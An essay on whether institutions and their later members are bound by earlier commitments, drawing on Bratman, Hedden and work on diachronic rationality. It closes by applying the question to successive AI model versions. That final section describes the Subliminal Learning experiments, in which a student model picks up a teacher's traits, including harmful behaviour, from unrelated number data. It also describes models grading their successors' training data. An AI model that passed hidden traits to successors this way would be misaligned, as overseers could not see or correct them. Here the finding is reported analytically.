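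Five of the new members would have voted against the policy. If they let it stand, the university still intends to make the lower offers, even though only two committee members are in favour. If they vote five to two to end it, the university has changed its mind by its usual procedure. Either way, they must accept the procedure, but they need not accept the policy. They may not even need to belong to the kernel. All seven could be serving only because committee work counts towards promotion, as long as enough people elsewhere in the university uphold the statutes. If the kernel were a single conscientious registrar, the procedure might end when she retired.

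The university has the policy only as long as its staff follow the procedure. If they stopped following the committee's decisions and admitted whomever they liked, the university would no longer have a policy of favouring pupils from the listed schools, even if all the staff happened to favour those pupils and the same applicants got in.

The policy would also lapse if everyone forgot it. Suppose new software omits the list of schools, nobody notices, and the staff make the standard offers. The minutes still record the vote, but it no longer affects what anyone does, so the university has stopped intending to make lower offers. If the university had promised an applicant a lower offer, the applicant could still hold it to that promise. By the same test, the rowing club with the unread minute book no longer intends to make its loan, but the water company still intends to replace the lead pipes,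 because its staff follow the manual.

### Guidance between generations

On Roth's reading, Bratman explains how an institution persists much as Lockeans explain how a person persists. Successive and perhaps overlapping groups accept similar rules, and there may be a causal explanation of how the later rules came from the earlier ones. Roth doubts that this continuity preserves the rules' authority across generations. Today's registrar may be in the kernel of today's university, but she never shared a policy with the senate of a century ago. Relative to that senate, she is in the penumbra, like the judge who works only for her salary. The old senators therefore could not have accused her of violating a shared policy.

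The woman preparing for her interview still has her morning's intention in the evening, but the retired committee members' intentions are no longer present in the committee, which has only a record and some people willing to act on it. Bratman rejects the idea that a person's earlier self strikes a bargain with the later one, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it. His reason applies at least as strongly to a committee whose members have died.

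Roth allows that Bratman may be realistic about this. Old rules may seem to have authority only because they resemble the rules that people share now, and each generation may be coping with its predecessors' institutions rather than taking part in them. The admissions case fits this fairly well. A new committee member who tells the staff to ignore a policy that nobody has repealed goes against a rule she shares with her present colleagues, that old policies stand until repealed. Her colleagues can criticise her for inconsistency, but her predecessors have no such complaint. The old decision guides the new committee only because its members, or others at the university, now accept a rule that gives it force.

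Roth also asks why Bratman needs shared intentions. If people in the penumbra comply for strategic reasons, and they may make up most of an institution, a simpler theory might explain everyone's compliance the same way. Bratman could reply that somebody has to impose the sanctions and pay the salaries. But those people might also be acting strategically, each doing his part because the others would penalise him if he didn't. A university could pass on its policies this way, so their persistence alone doesn't show that a kernel with shared intentions is necessary.

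### Intentions without reasons

Brown objects that Bratman leaves out much of what we need to judge institutions. Bratman counts what an institution accepts as a belief only when it is closely tied to the evidence, but he doesn't explain what an institution's evidence is. It can't be whatever the institution feeds into its procedures, because an oil company might exclude well-attested facts about climate change and include fringe theories. It also can't be everything an institution's members know. In one of Brown's cases, a man in a university department is sexually harassing a colleague, and only the two of them know. The department has an excellent reporting system that neither has used, yet it would seem blameworthy for doing nothing if its evidence included everything its members knew.

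Reasons for action raise a similar problem. Brown imagines two companies that adopt the same green policy. One has often accepted lower returns to protect the environment, while the other always puts profit first. Only the first deserves praise, though neither company's procedure specified a reason for adopting the policy.

Bratman allows that an institution can build an aim into a decision, as when it resolves to send supplies *in order to* relieve suffering. The people who carry out the decision must then be responsive to that aim. Brown replies that the aim may be a pretext. An oil company could resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta in order to protect the birds, and really protect them, but do both only because green investors were checking.

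Counting the members' reasons doesn't help much either. If an institution acts for a reason whenever more than 70 per cent of the relevant members support the action for that reason, it is hard to say why the threshold should be 70 rather than 71. Brown also borrows a case from Lackey in which 60 museum guards all justifiably believe that one of the guards is planning a theft, but twenty suspect Albert, twenty Bernard and twenty Cecil. The group's belief seems justified, although no single reason is shared by most of the guards. Brown suggests exploring an approach that ascribes plans directly to institutions, without constructing those plans from individuals' intentions.

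These objections count more against Bratman's account of institutional belief and blame than against his account of persistence. New members can take over an intention more easily if they don't have to find out why their predecessors formed it. But they may need the reason when an unfamiliar case comes up. Suppose an online school sends few pupils to university because most are adults retraining for work. The policy alone doesn't determine whether the school goes on the list, since a committee concerned with fairness might include it and one concerned with publicity might not.

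If the old committee had written an aim into the policy, even only for show, the newcomers could apply that aim to the online school. Hindriks proposes that if institutions can act for no reason, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so. An institution whose members change often also has a practical motive to avoid it.

### When the rules of procedure change too

The example has so far kept the university's statutes fixed, but universities change those too. Suppose the senate abolishes the admissions committee, gives its powers to a dean and decides that existing policies stand until she changes them. Bratman can easily explain why the lower offers continue. People still accept the senate's procedure, and under it the dean inherits the committee's decisions.

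The university may later replace the senate, and then the senate's successor. Since Bratman doesn't require a single highest rule, he could still regard the university as the same institution, provided that each set of rules overlapped sufficiently with the one before. The admissions policy could then outlast every rule that had produced it, so something other than its origin would have to make it the university's present intention. This is the reverse of the law student's case, in which the overall plan stays in place while a detail changes.

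A rule that earlier decisions stand would connect an institution's old procedures with its new ones. The senate wrote such a rule for the dean, but people can also share an unwritten policy of treating old decisions as binding. The continuing rule might also come from outside the institution. If Parliament abolished the senate and transferred all its decisions to a new council, people's acceptance of Parliament's authority could connect the senate's procedures with the council's.

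A revolution is a harder case. Suppose a military government dissolves the senate, dismisses the dean and appoints a governor, who gives no instructions about admissions. Out of habit, the staff keep making the lower offers and rejecting proposals that conflict with them. The policy still works as an intention does, but it no longer rests on any procedure that anyone accepts.

Bratman holds that institutional intentions are outputs of accepted procedures that count as intentions because of how they function. In this case, the function remains but the accepted procedure does not. If he insists on an accepted procedure, the university stopped intending to make the lower offers on the day of the coup, although nothing changed in the admissions office. If he treats the function as enough, an intention can survive without any rules of procedure, and the rules explain how institutions form plans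 better than they explain how institutions keep them. The second answer fits the staff's behaviour better, but it makes an institution's intention harder to distinguish from a habit that its staff happen to share.

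## Do later members have reason to keep earlier commitments?

A company's staff may keep carrying out an old decision because the rules require it or out of habit. This explains why the decision lasts, but it doesn't show that people with the power to cancel it have any reason to keep it.

The water company's old board resolved to replace lead pipes free for any householder who asks. Suppose the five new directors have read the resolution and disagree with it. They would rather treat the water with a chemical that keeps lead from dissolving and spend the savings on fixing leaks. They have the votes to repeal the policy. Do they have any reason to keep it, apart from the merits of new pipes?

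One argument for keeping earlier commitments is that the company is an agent, and a rational agent does not drop its plans whenever its opinions change. This assumes that a rational person has to be consistent with her own past attitudes, which some philosophers deny.

### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, thinks there is no deep contrast between one person who keeps changing his mind and a group of people who disagree. He describes a physicist called Fickle Frank, who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and afternoon tea without learning anything new. Most of us would call Frank irrational, but we wouldn't say the same of a conference where physicists defend at least a dozen interpretations. Hedden answers that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and that if they all had the same evidence,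 they ought to agree.

A *time-slice* is a person as he or she is at one moment. Hedden holds that we should assess the time-slices of one person in the same way as we assess different people, and he divides this view into two theses:

- **Synchronicity:** what attitudes you ought to have now does not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. Your past can still matter indirectly, by affecting your present state of mind.
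- **Impartiality:** when you work out what to think, your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

His main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine in New York scans a woman and vaporises her body, while creating exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But if the Los Angeles duplicate receives new evidence, we can work out what she should believe just by knowing what evidence she has, without settling that dispute.

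The standard rule for revising beliefs, *Conditionalization*, does require us to settle it. The rule is that after learning E, a person's confidence in H should equal her earlier confidence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

The rule constrains the duplicate only if she is the person who had the earlier confidence. Hedden concludes that we should reject the rule and any other norm of rationality that depends on who is identical to whom.

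He also argues from the idea that being rational means thinking sensibly given one's perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. In an example he takes from Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by sea, her memory of the journey is replaced on arrival with a memory of mountains. A traveller who crossed the mountains was certain of her route on the way and has learned nothing relevant since, so Conditionalization requires her to stay certain. Hedden thinks her confidence should fall to one half, because she would remember mountains either way.

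Companies face identity puzzles too. If the water company splits into a northern and a southern company, each with a copy of the manual, each board can decide what to think about lead without first finding out which company is the original, although the companies' creditors may well need to know.

In *Individuals as groups, groups as individuals*, on the Oxford University Press blog, Hedden compares a person to a group whose members each exist for only a short time. On this view, memory is a kind of testimony from past selves, and an intention is like their advice or command. Whether to follow it depends on how good an adviser the past self was and on the consequences of disobeying. A smoker who bets a friend that he won't smoke for a month gives his later selves more to lose by smoking. For the new directors, the old resolution is also advice from the people who used to have their jobs.

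If Hedden is right that a person need not defer to her own past, it is hard to see why five strangers should defer to the old board. But even if a person should defer to her past, it doesn't follow that the strangers should defer to the board, since her reason may depend on something about a single human mind that a company lacks.

### Why rational people are usually stable

Hedden still argues that Frank is irrational, by appealing to *Uniqueness*, the controversial thesis that any body of evidence supports only one rational set of beliefs. Frank's evidence doesn't change during the day, so at most one of his four opinions can fit it. If people always believe what their evidence supports, their beliefs will change only when their evidence does, even without a rule that requires stability.

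Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, doubts that this works even if Uniqueness is true. If a person's evidence consists of his beliefs, Frank's evidence changes every time he changes his mind. If it consists only of his present experiences, he has too little evidence to support much. A company is in a better position than Frank, because its water tests can stay on file whatever its directors think.

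Uniqueness gives much less support to policies. Hedden accepts that Uniqueness is less plausible for preferences than for beliefs, since rationality does not require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The old and new directors could agree on every fact about lead and still disagree about how much a small reduction in risk is worth.

A review of Hedden's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point with the example of a student called Capricious Carrie. She wants a degree, but one day she plans to become a doctor and the next day a journalist. If she keeps switching, she will never graduate, yet each day's plan fits her wish for a degree, so no time-slice of Carrie is irrational. The reviewer suggests that she may lack decisiveness rather than rationality. A company that changed its policy on pipes after every annual election would be in the same position.

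### The case for norms about change

Jennifer Rose Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, argues that some failures of rationality only show up over time. In her example, a man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He involuntarily discards the study and stays as confident as before. His beliefs now fit his remaining evidence, so they count as rational on the time-slice view, although discarding evidence is a standard example of irrationality. Hedden considers a similar case, in which a racial bias makes someone forget the evidence against a belief. He accepts that once the bias has gone, the belief may be rational despite its unfortunate history.

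Carr also imagines someone whose entire outlook changes at random every minute. When asked where she is from, she says Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at every moment, but she is surely doing worse than someone whose beliefs change only in response to evidence. Carr takes this to show that there are *diachronic norms*, which govern how attitudes at different times should fit together. She defends a strong one, that we should change our beliefs only by updating on new evidence. Nobody can fully obey it, because everyone forgets things, but Carr argues that a person who can't be coherent over time should at least be coherent now, just as a driver who has failed to avoid a speeding ticket still has to pay it.

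Electing five new directors does not itself provide evidence about lead. If Carr's norm applies to companies, the water company should not stop believing that its pipes are unsafe just because the shareholders elected different directors. But the new directors may bring evidence, for instance if one is a water chemist. They may also agree that the pipes are unsafe but prefer another remedy, which would not violate the norm.

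In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that people should sometimes keep beliefs that their present evidence no longer supports. Suppose you build a duplicate of your own brain in a vat and switch it on. It has the same apparent memories as you, so your evidence may no longer show which of the two you are. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the ordinary person, since you have learned nothing you would earlier have considered a reason for doubt. If you became unsure, your beliefs would predictably become less accurate. Someone could also exploit you by selling you a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if you went to school, then buying it back for 60 cents after you began to doubt that you did.

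If a fire destroyed the water company's test results but not its manual, Schwarz's principle would seem to require the company to go on believing that the pipes are unsafe. It would not require this of the new directors, because they never held that belief and the manual is only testimony to them. The principle therefore applies only if the company itself held the belief.

Podgorski is willing to grant Synchronicity but denies that it rules out diachronic norms. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow never moves because it does not move at any single instant. Similarly, a person can break a policeman's order "Don't move!" only over a period of time, not at an instant. Podgorski proposes that diachronic norms govern processes that take time, such as reasoning.

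In his example, Minnie promises to come to his party. She is a habitual liar, but she superstitiously keeps any promise made on the thirteenth of the month, which is today. He starts to form the belief that she will come, and forgets the date just as he finishes forming it. His remaining evidence suggests that she will stay away. Still, the belief was a sensible response to what he knew while he was reasoning, and he has had no time to react to losing that evidence. *Continuing on* (2015) likewise suggests that changing one's beliefs while the evidence stays the same is wrong because it undermines reasoning, which necessarily takes time.

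Podgorski adds a case in which lightning interrupts one woman halfway through a piece of reasoning. Elsewhere, lightning puts a second woman's brain into the state the first would have reached next, and she goes on to form the belief. Together they go through every stage of good reasoning, but neither forms a belief in response to the evidence, because nothing connects the two halves.

Successive boards can supply the missing causal connection between evidence and belief. If the old directors commission tests in March and the new ones draw a conclusion from the report in June, the evidence causes the belief. A norm for reasoning could then apply to the whole process, and the new board would violate it by ignoring half of the results. The board could still reopen a question that its predecessors had settled without violating the norm, since that would begin a new process.

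*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a more practical norm, to fill in the details of one's partial plans, though it also explores whether a purely synchronic norm could serve the same purpose. The old board's resolution was a partial plan because it left open which streets to dig up first. The new directors may have to decide this as long as the policy stands. But a norm to complete plans doesn't forbid abandoning them, and if the directors repeal the resolution, they have no plan left to complete.

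### Why reversals look foolish

In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) offers an explanation of why such norms seem to exist even if they don't. He compares contestants on two game shows, each of whom puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then chooses a box to take home.

The first contestant knows that one box contains a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She puts her voucher in the box with the beach holiday, which she slightly prefers, then changes her mind and goes skiing without the voucher. The second contestant wants a ranch holiday and puts her voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing one. She then learns that the ranch holiday is in the other box, so she takes that box and goes without the voucher. Both would have done better to put the voucher in the other box, but only the first seems to have acted irrationally.

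Doody suggests that this is because the first contestant could have hidden her mistake. If she had taken the beach holiday, everything would have seemed to go to plan, whereas the second contestant could not have hidden her bad luck. People want to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves, partly to seem like good teammates, and fickle people make worse teammates because they are hard to predict. The first contestant has this desire when she switches, and switching frustrates it. We can therefore criticise her without appealing to any norm about how her choices should fit together over time.

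Directors care about their reputations too, but a new board can say that the previous management got it wrong. Doody's account would therefore also explain why the party newcomers look less fickle for dropping their predecessors' tax pledge than the people who made it would.

### Losses that two boards make together

An older argument for diachronic norms is that people who violate them can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. In Hedden's example, a woman thinks that E is 50 per cent likely and that H is 75 per cent likely if E is true. But if she learns E, her confidence in H will be only 65 per cent. A bookmaker pays her a cent to accept the first two bets below and, if E turns out to be true, another cent to accept the third.

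| | E and H | E and not-H | Not-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, made before she learns about E | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2, made at the same time | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, made after she learns E | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The woman considers each bet fair when she accepts it. Hedden replies that her earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people each do what is best for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't usually call the prisoners irrational, and we can call the woman irrational only if we already assume that her earlier and later selves should act as a unit.

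Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, think this assumption is sometimes right, both for one person and for several. They start from David Christensen's story about a couple out shopping. One thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rain and the other thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. A bookmaker makes a separate bet with each of them, and together they lose $1 whatever the weather. Christensen saw nothing irrational in a couple disagreeing about rain, and inferred that such losses don't show that a single person is irrational either.

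Easwaran and Stern agree as long as the couple's opinions about rain don't matter to anything the couple is doing together. But suppose they are buying dinner. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys the ingredients for a roast. They have failed at something they both wanted and could easily have discussed. On this view, people or time-slices are under rational pressure to be coherent with each other when they share some value and can coordinate.

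The reason to agree depends on both shared values and the ability to coordinate. Two congressmen from the same party, Paul and Mitch, take opposite gambles on the stock market, and the party loses a point in the polls whether the market rises or falls. They should have coordinated. Paul has no such reason to agree with Nancy, who belongs to the opposing party, or with Sheldon, a donor who shares his aims but may not legally discuss strategy with him. Similarly, a man whose values change completely in a religious conversion may regard his earlier self as a competitor. The pressure to agree varies with how many values people share and how easily they can coordinate.

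Easwaran and Stern add in a note that when people join and leave a group, different people may be under this pressure at different times. They also suggest groups should often make coordination possible, for instance by giving some members the job of passing on information.

The water company's two boards presumably both want safe water at a reasonable price. But they can coordinate in only one direction, since the old directors can leave reports for the new ones, but the new ones can't change what the old ones did. Suppose the old board has trained forty pipe fitters and filled a yard with pipe. If the new board builds a treatment plant, customers may pay for most of two schemes without getting the full benefit of either. The new directors therefore have a reason to take the existing scheme into account, perhaps by finishing the pipework in the worst streets and treating the rest of the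 water. That reason is weaker if the shareholders elected the new directors to cut costs before a sale, because the two boards then have much less of a shared goal.

A time-slice theorist could give the directors much the same advice. They need only ask how best to make the water safe from now on, given the fitters and the pipe. Continuing to dig just because the old board had spent so much would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

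### Whether groups should aim at coherence

Lara Buchak and Pettit (2015) asked whether a group has to pursue coherence separately or gets it automatically by responding to its reasons. Niko Kolodny had defended the second answer for individuals. Evidence can't support both a proposition and its negation, so a person who believes only what her evidence supports will never contradict herself and needs no further rule against contradictions.

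According to Hedden's *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Buchak and Pettit argue that responding to evidence does not ensure coherence in groups, and that it may therefore be doubtful whether it does in individuals. They treat members' opinions as a group's evidence, since a group learns about the world through its members. In a discursive dilemma, one majority believes P, another believes Q, and a third denies that both are true. A group that followed all three majorities would respond to its evidence and still contradict itself, so it needs coherence as a separate aim.

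Hedden answers that evidence has to be true, while a majority's opinion may be false. Those three claims can't all be true, so true evidence could never support them all. He would base a group's beliefs on evidence, such as the evidence that at least one member has or that most members have. He doesn't choose between these options, and he concedes that his approach is less plausible for a group's preferences.

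If a company's evidence is its directors' opinions, as Buchak and Pettit hold, electing a new board can replace all of that evidence in a day and overturn the company's beliefs. Hedden gives past beliefs no authority, but on his account the company should often keep its beliefs after the same election. Its evidence is the water tests, so the election may change very little, provided the new directors read them.

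Even if Buchak and Pettit are right, the new directors can achieve coherence by repealing the policy, as the party newcomers could by cancelling the tax pledge. Only Pettit's separate argument from credibility supports keeping the earlier commitment.

### Four reasons to keep the policy

The new directors could have four different reasons to keep a policy they disagree with, and the time-slice view threatens only one of them.

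| Reason | Source of the reason | If the time-slice view is right |
|---|---|---|
| The old decision is evidence | What the old board knew | Survives, but an outsider's decision can count as much |
| Being predictable is useful | How others will respond in future | Survives |
| Outsiders relied on the policy | What the company told them and what they did as a result | Survives, but needs support from outside the view |
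| Consistency for its own sake | The bare fact that the company decided otherwise | Disappears |

Hedden thinks you should adopt the opinion of anyone who you believe has all your evidence and more, and assesses it rationally, whether that is your past self or a weather forecaster. The old board will rarely meet this standard, because the new board has the old test results and later ones too. The old board's decision to replace lead pipes then counts as ordinary advice, and carries no more weight than the same decision by an equally well-informed company in the next county. If the old board merely copied that company, the two decisions together provide little more evidence than one. Both decisions are also better evidence that lead is dangerous than that replacing pipes is worth the money.

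**Predictability.** Local plumbers may have hired apprentices for the scheme, and the council may have planned its roadworks around it. If the company often changes course without warning, the plumbers and the council will be less willing to cooperate next time. This reason concerns the future, so Hedden can accept it. But it is mainly a reason to give notice. A board that announces the end of the scheme a year in advance keeps most of the benefit of being predictable, and a board loses little by changing a policy that nobody outside the company has heard of.

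**Reliance.** A householder who turned down a plumber's cheap offer after the company accepted her application can demand her new pipe or compensation, even if the company has given her notice. The time-slice view is consistent with this, because it concerns which attitudes are rational, and the directors can take a promise into account like any other fact. If nobody tells them about the promise, they may act rationally in ignoring it, but the company still owes her the pipe.

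The view doesn't explain why this company, rather than the one in the next county, owes the debt. To explain that, it has to matter that this is the same company that made the promise, and Hedden thinks such facts about identity don't in themselves affect what one should believe. As Hedden notes on the Oxford University Press blog, Derek Parfit held, more controversially, that personal identity over time is unimportant for morality too. Anyone who thought the same about companies would need another basis for the debt, perhaps that the new directors took over the company's money along with its promises. In any case, the obligation is limited, since the directors can meet it by honouring the applications already accepted and closing the scheme to new ones.

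Consistency is a separate reason only if the directors should still give the old decision some weight after allowing for the other three reasons. Suppose the old board also resolved to begin every meeting with the finance report. No outsider knows or cares, and the new directors understand meetings as well as their predecessors did. Hedden would let them change the order whenever they liked. Carr's norm allows this because the directors need not change any belief, and Podgorski's allows it because they are not interrupting any reasoning. Easwaran and Stern could not point to any shared aim that would suffer. The main arguments for diachronic norms therefore give the directors no reason to keep a policy merely because the company once adopted it.

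## What passes from one model version to the next

The water company's new directors can read the manual and decide how much weight to give it. But a new version of an AI model has no opinions before training to weigh against its predecessor's. Anything it inherits must come from its training or from text it receives afterwards. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it interviewed the model about its retirement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes an answer expressing hope that the model's "spark" would survive in some form and guide later models.

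A belief or commitment might survive in any of three ways. A *record* keeps past judgments where somebody can consult them. A *binding rule* makes later judgments follow the record until someone with the authority to do so changes it. A *cause of resemblance* makes a new version behave like an old one without anyone consulting past judgments, much as children pick up their parents' accent. Courts and committees have both a record and a rule that makes it binding. If one model version promises never to flatter its users, and the next version doesn't flatter them either, this could be due to a record and a rule, or the versions might only resemble each other.

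### Old weights and new weights

A developer usually trains a language model in two stages. The model's weights start as random numbers. In *pretraining*, a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions. People or other models write example answers or score the model's own answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make answers like the examples or the high-scoring ones more likely.

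A developer can make a successor by training the old weights further, which is a little like sending an officer of the club on a course, or by starting again from random weights, which is more like appointing a stranger. Between these two options, it can go back to the weights as they stood after pretraining and redo only the post-training.

If the developer continues training the old weights, the new version will tend to resemble the old one closely, because it keeps whatever the new training does not change, including habits that nobody noticed or wanted. If the old version avoided flattery, the new one probably will too, unless the new examples reward flattery. But the weights are a poor record of the old version's commitments, because they contain no list that anyone could look up, and nothing in them protects a habit from training meant to improve something else.

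Outsiders often can't tell which method a developer has used. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next Claude model from November to January, which suggests that this version would be trained from scratch. Model names are not much help. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 model names as active, including five versions of Opus numbered from 4.6 to 5.5. The list gives each model's status and earliest retirement date, but not which earlier model, if any, it was built from. Opus 5 could be Opus 4.8 after more training, or a new model that resembles it for other reasons.

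### A specification applied to successive versions

The most obvious counterpart of a club's rulebook is the developer's specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. When Anthropic announced its constitution, it described the document as "the final authority" on how the company wants Claude to be and behave. Any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with both its letter and its spirit. Amanda Askell, who works on the constitution at Anthropic, told Lawfare that the aim is to avoid training anything into the model that goes against the constitution.

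The two documents are written for different readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is meant mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or what the company intended.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Claude | Staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers |
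| Main contents | Values and the reasons for them, with a few absolute prohibitions | Rules and defaults ranked by authority, with worked examples |
| Use in training | At several stages, including by Claude to produce training data | A target to train towards and test against |
| Advice on the text | Outside experts and earlier Claude models | OpenAI's staff and the public |

A specification affects a model only after the developer turns it into training. The developer might, for example, write conversations that illustrate a rule and reward answers that follow it. The new version then has dispositions that fit the text to some degree. It may also have learned the text itself, since Anthropic uses some training data to help Claude understand the constitution. OpenAI uses a technique called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. A model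 that does this is more like a new committee member consulting the minutes than a model that has only acquired the right habits is.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its deployed models do not fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest text, which is meant to be up to three months ahead of the models. Training can accidentally teach something the Spec forbids, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently when the situation changes. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs may depart from the constitution, and that the constitution does not fully fit some of the company's specialised models.

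Both companies revise their texts. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed wording, any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an update on 18 August that removed guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering. On 29 October the company reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that do more consequential work need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

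Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the one before it. He found that the "red line" principles were unchanged, and that the order in which a model should obey OpenAI, developers and users was essentially the same. OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake. It had also lowered the rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can override, and added a section on supporting human oversight and correction. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the text now calls the model "GPT", where earlier texts said "the assistant". Either term applies to whichever version is in service, including later ones.

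A specification records the developer's decisions, not the assurances that a model version gives users in conversation. According to OpenAI, its Model Spec instructs models to be polite without telling white lies that amount to flattery. If successive GPT versions refuse to flatter, they do so because OpenAI has kept this rule and trained them on it, regardless of what an earlier version may have told anyone. This is one reason to ask whether the commitment belongs to the developer alone.

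Anthropic's statement about final authority makes the constitution binding on the rest of Claude's training, much as a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, but it doesn't give an earlier constitution authority over a later one. Anthropic replaced the previous constitution, a list of separate principles, after concluding that models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them.

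OpenAI comes slightly closer to a rule about its own past decisions. It compares the Spec to a constitution together with case law, and says that published rules constrain change by forcing it to be explicit. An old rule then stands until the company openly removes it. This is weaker than stare decisis because OpenAI can remove a rule without finding that it was badly wrong, or wrong at all. It resembles the university statute under which an admissions policy stands until a later committee votes to end it. The constraint also depends on OpenAI continuing to publish its rules.

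Earlier models have a small part in this process at Anthropic, which asked "prior iterations of Claude" for comments while writing the constitution. The company expects to keep seeking outside experts' views on future versions of the constitution, but its announcement does not promise Claude models a say. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic should always ask Askell and the latest Claude Opus about any change, and announce publicly when it overrides either of them. The retiring version would then be roughly like a departing committee member who may comment on the new rules before they take effect but cannot veto them.

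### Earlier models that write and grade training data

Claude models have a larger influence on their successors through the data they produce. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write documents and conversations, to write answers that fit the constitution's values, and to rank possible answers. The company can use all of this to train future versions. The practice grew out of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic began using to train Claude models in 2023. In the original method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. A model also picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developer rewards the model being trained for producing the preferred kind of answer.

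Suppose a user shows the model a weak poem, and the older Claude compares two possible replies, one that praises the poem warmly and one that points out two clumsy lines. If it ranks the honest reply higher, it has applied the constitution to a particular case, and its ranking helps shape the next version. Over many thousands of such comparisons, the older model's interpretation of the constitution affects the next version as much as the constitution's wording does.

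Rankings of answers reach the new version as adjustments to its weights, which reflect whatever distinguished the preferred answers from the others. If the preferred replies were honest but also happened to be shorter, the new version may learn to be brief. The process resembles precedent, but in Horty's model of precedent, later judges are bound by the reason the first court gave. Rankings don't include a reason, so training may reinforce the wrong one, and no one may notice until an unusual case comes up.

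The older model can pass on its mistakes in the same way. If it slightly favours flattery, it may rank warm replies a little too high, and a successor trained on those rankings may be even more lenient when it grades the next model's answers. Going back to the constitution for each new version should limit the drift, as long as someone other than the model with the bias checks the results. A model that filters training data raises a similar problem, because it leaves in any flattery it fails to recognise.

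The developer can keep the rankings and inspect them later, so they form a record. But no rule requires Anthropic to show that old rankings were wrong before discarding them or having a newer model redo them. The new version does not look up the rankings after training, and they affect it only by having made it resemble the earlier version.

Models also help with the research behind their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with less and less human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)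 reports that he said the delay could grow. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards two weeks as wholly inadequate. For inheritance, the scope of the wait matters more than its length, because it delays a version's influence on its successors' capabilities but does not limit which of its habits or judgments they take over.

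### Distillation

In distillation, a developer has one model (the *teacher*) answer a set of prompts, then trains another (the *student*) to give the same answers. Unlike training with an older model as a grader, distillation uses the teacher's own behaviour as the standard, and nobody has to compare that behaviour with a specification. Developers often use distillation to make a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one.

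If the teacher doesn't flatter people about their poems, the student probably won't either, at least on prompts like those in the training set. Its behaviour on other prompts is less certain. Training also doesn't separate the teacher's considered policies from its accidental habits, so the student may learn from the same answers both to assess poems honestly and to use a lot of semicolons.

Distillation works just as well between companies as within one. Anthropic complains that rivals use it illicitly to copy advanced capabilities without building equally strong safeguards, and says it has cut the rate of such copying by more than 90 per cent. A rival's model could in principle learn to answer more like Claude Opus 5 than the next Claude does. But nobody would conclude that the rival's model had inherited Anthropic's commitments, or that a user could hold the rival to an assurance Opus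 5 had given. Resemblance is therefore weak evidence that commitments have passed from one model to another, because distillation can make a student model very similar to its teacher without giving it a record to consult or a reason to stay as it is.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Ordinary distillation passes on what the teacher's answers show. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also acquire traits that its training data does not mention. In their basic experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than a list of numbers. They then took the same original model, without the instruction about the animal, and trained it as the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. To test whether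 the student had acquired the teacher's preference, they asked it for its favourite animal.

Before this training, the model named the owl about 12 per cent of the time; afterwards, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal showed no such change. The researchers found similar results with other animals and with trees, and also when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Some students also gave harmful answers after training on numbers from a teacher that the researchers had trained to behave badly.

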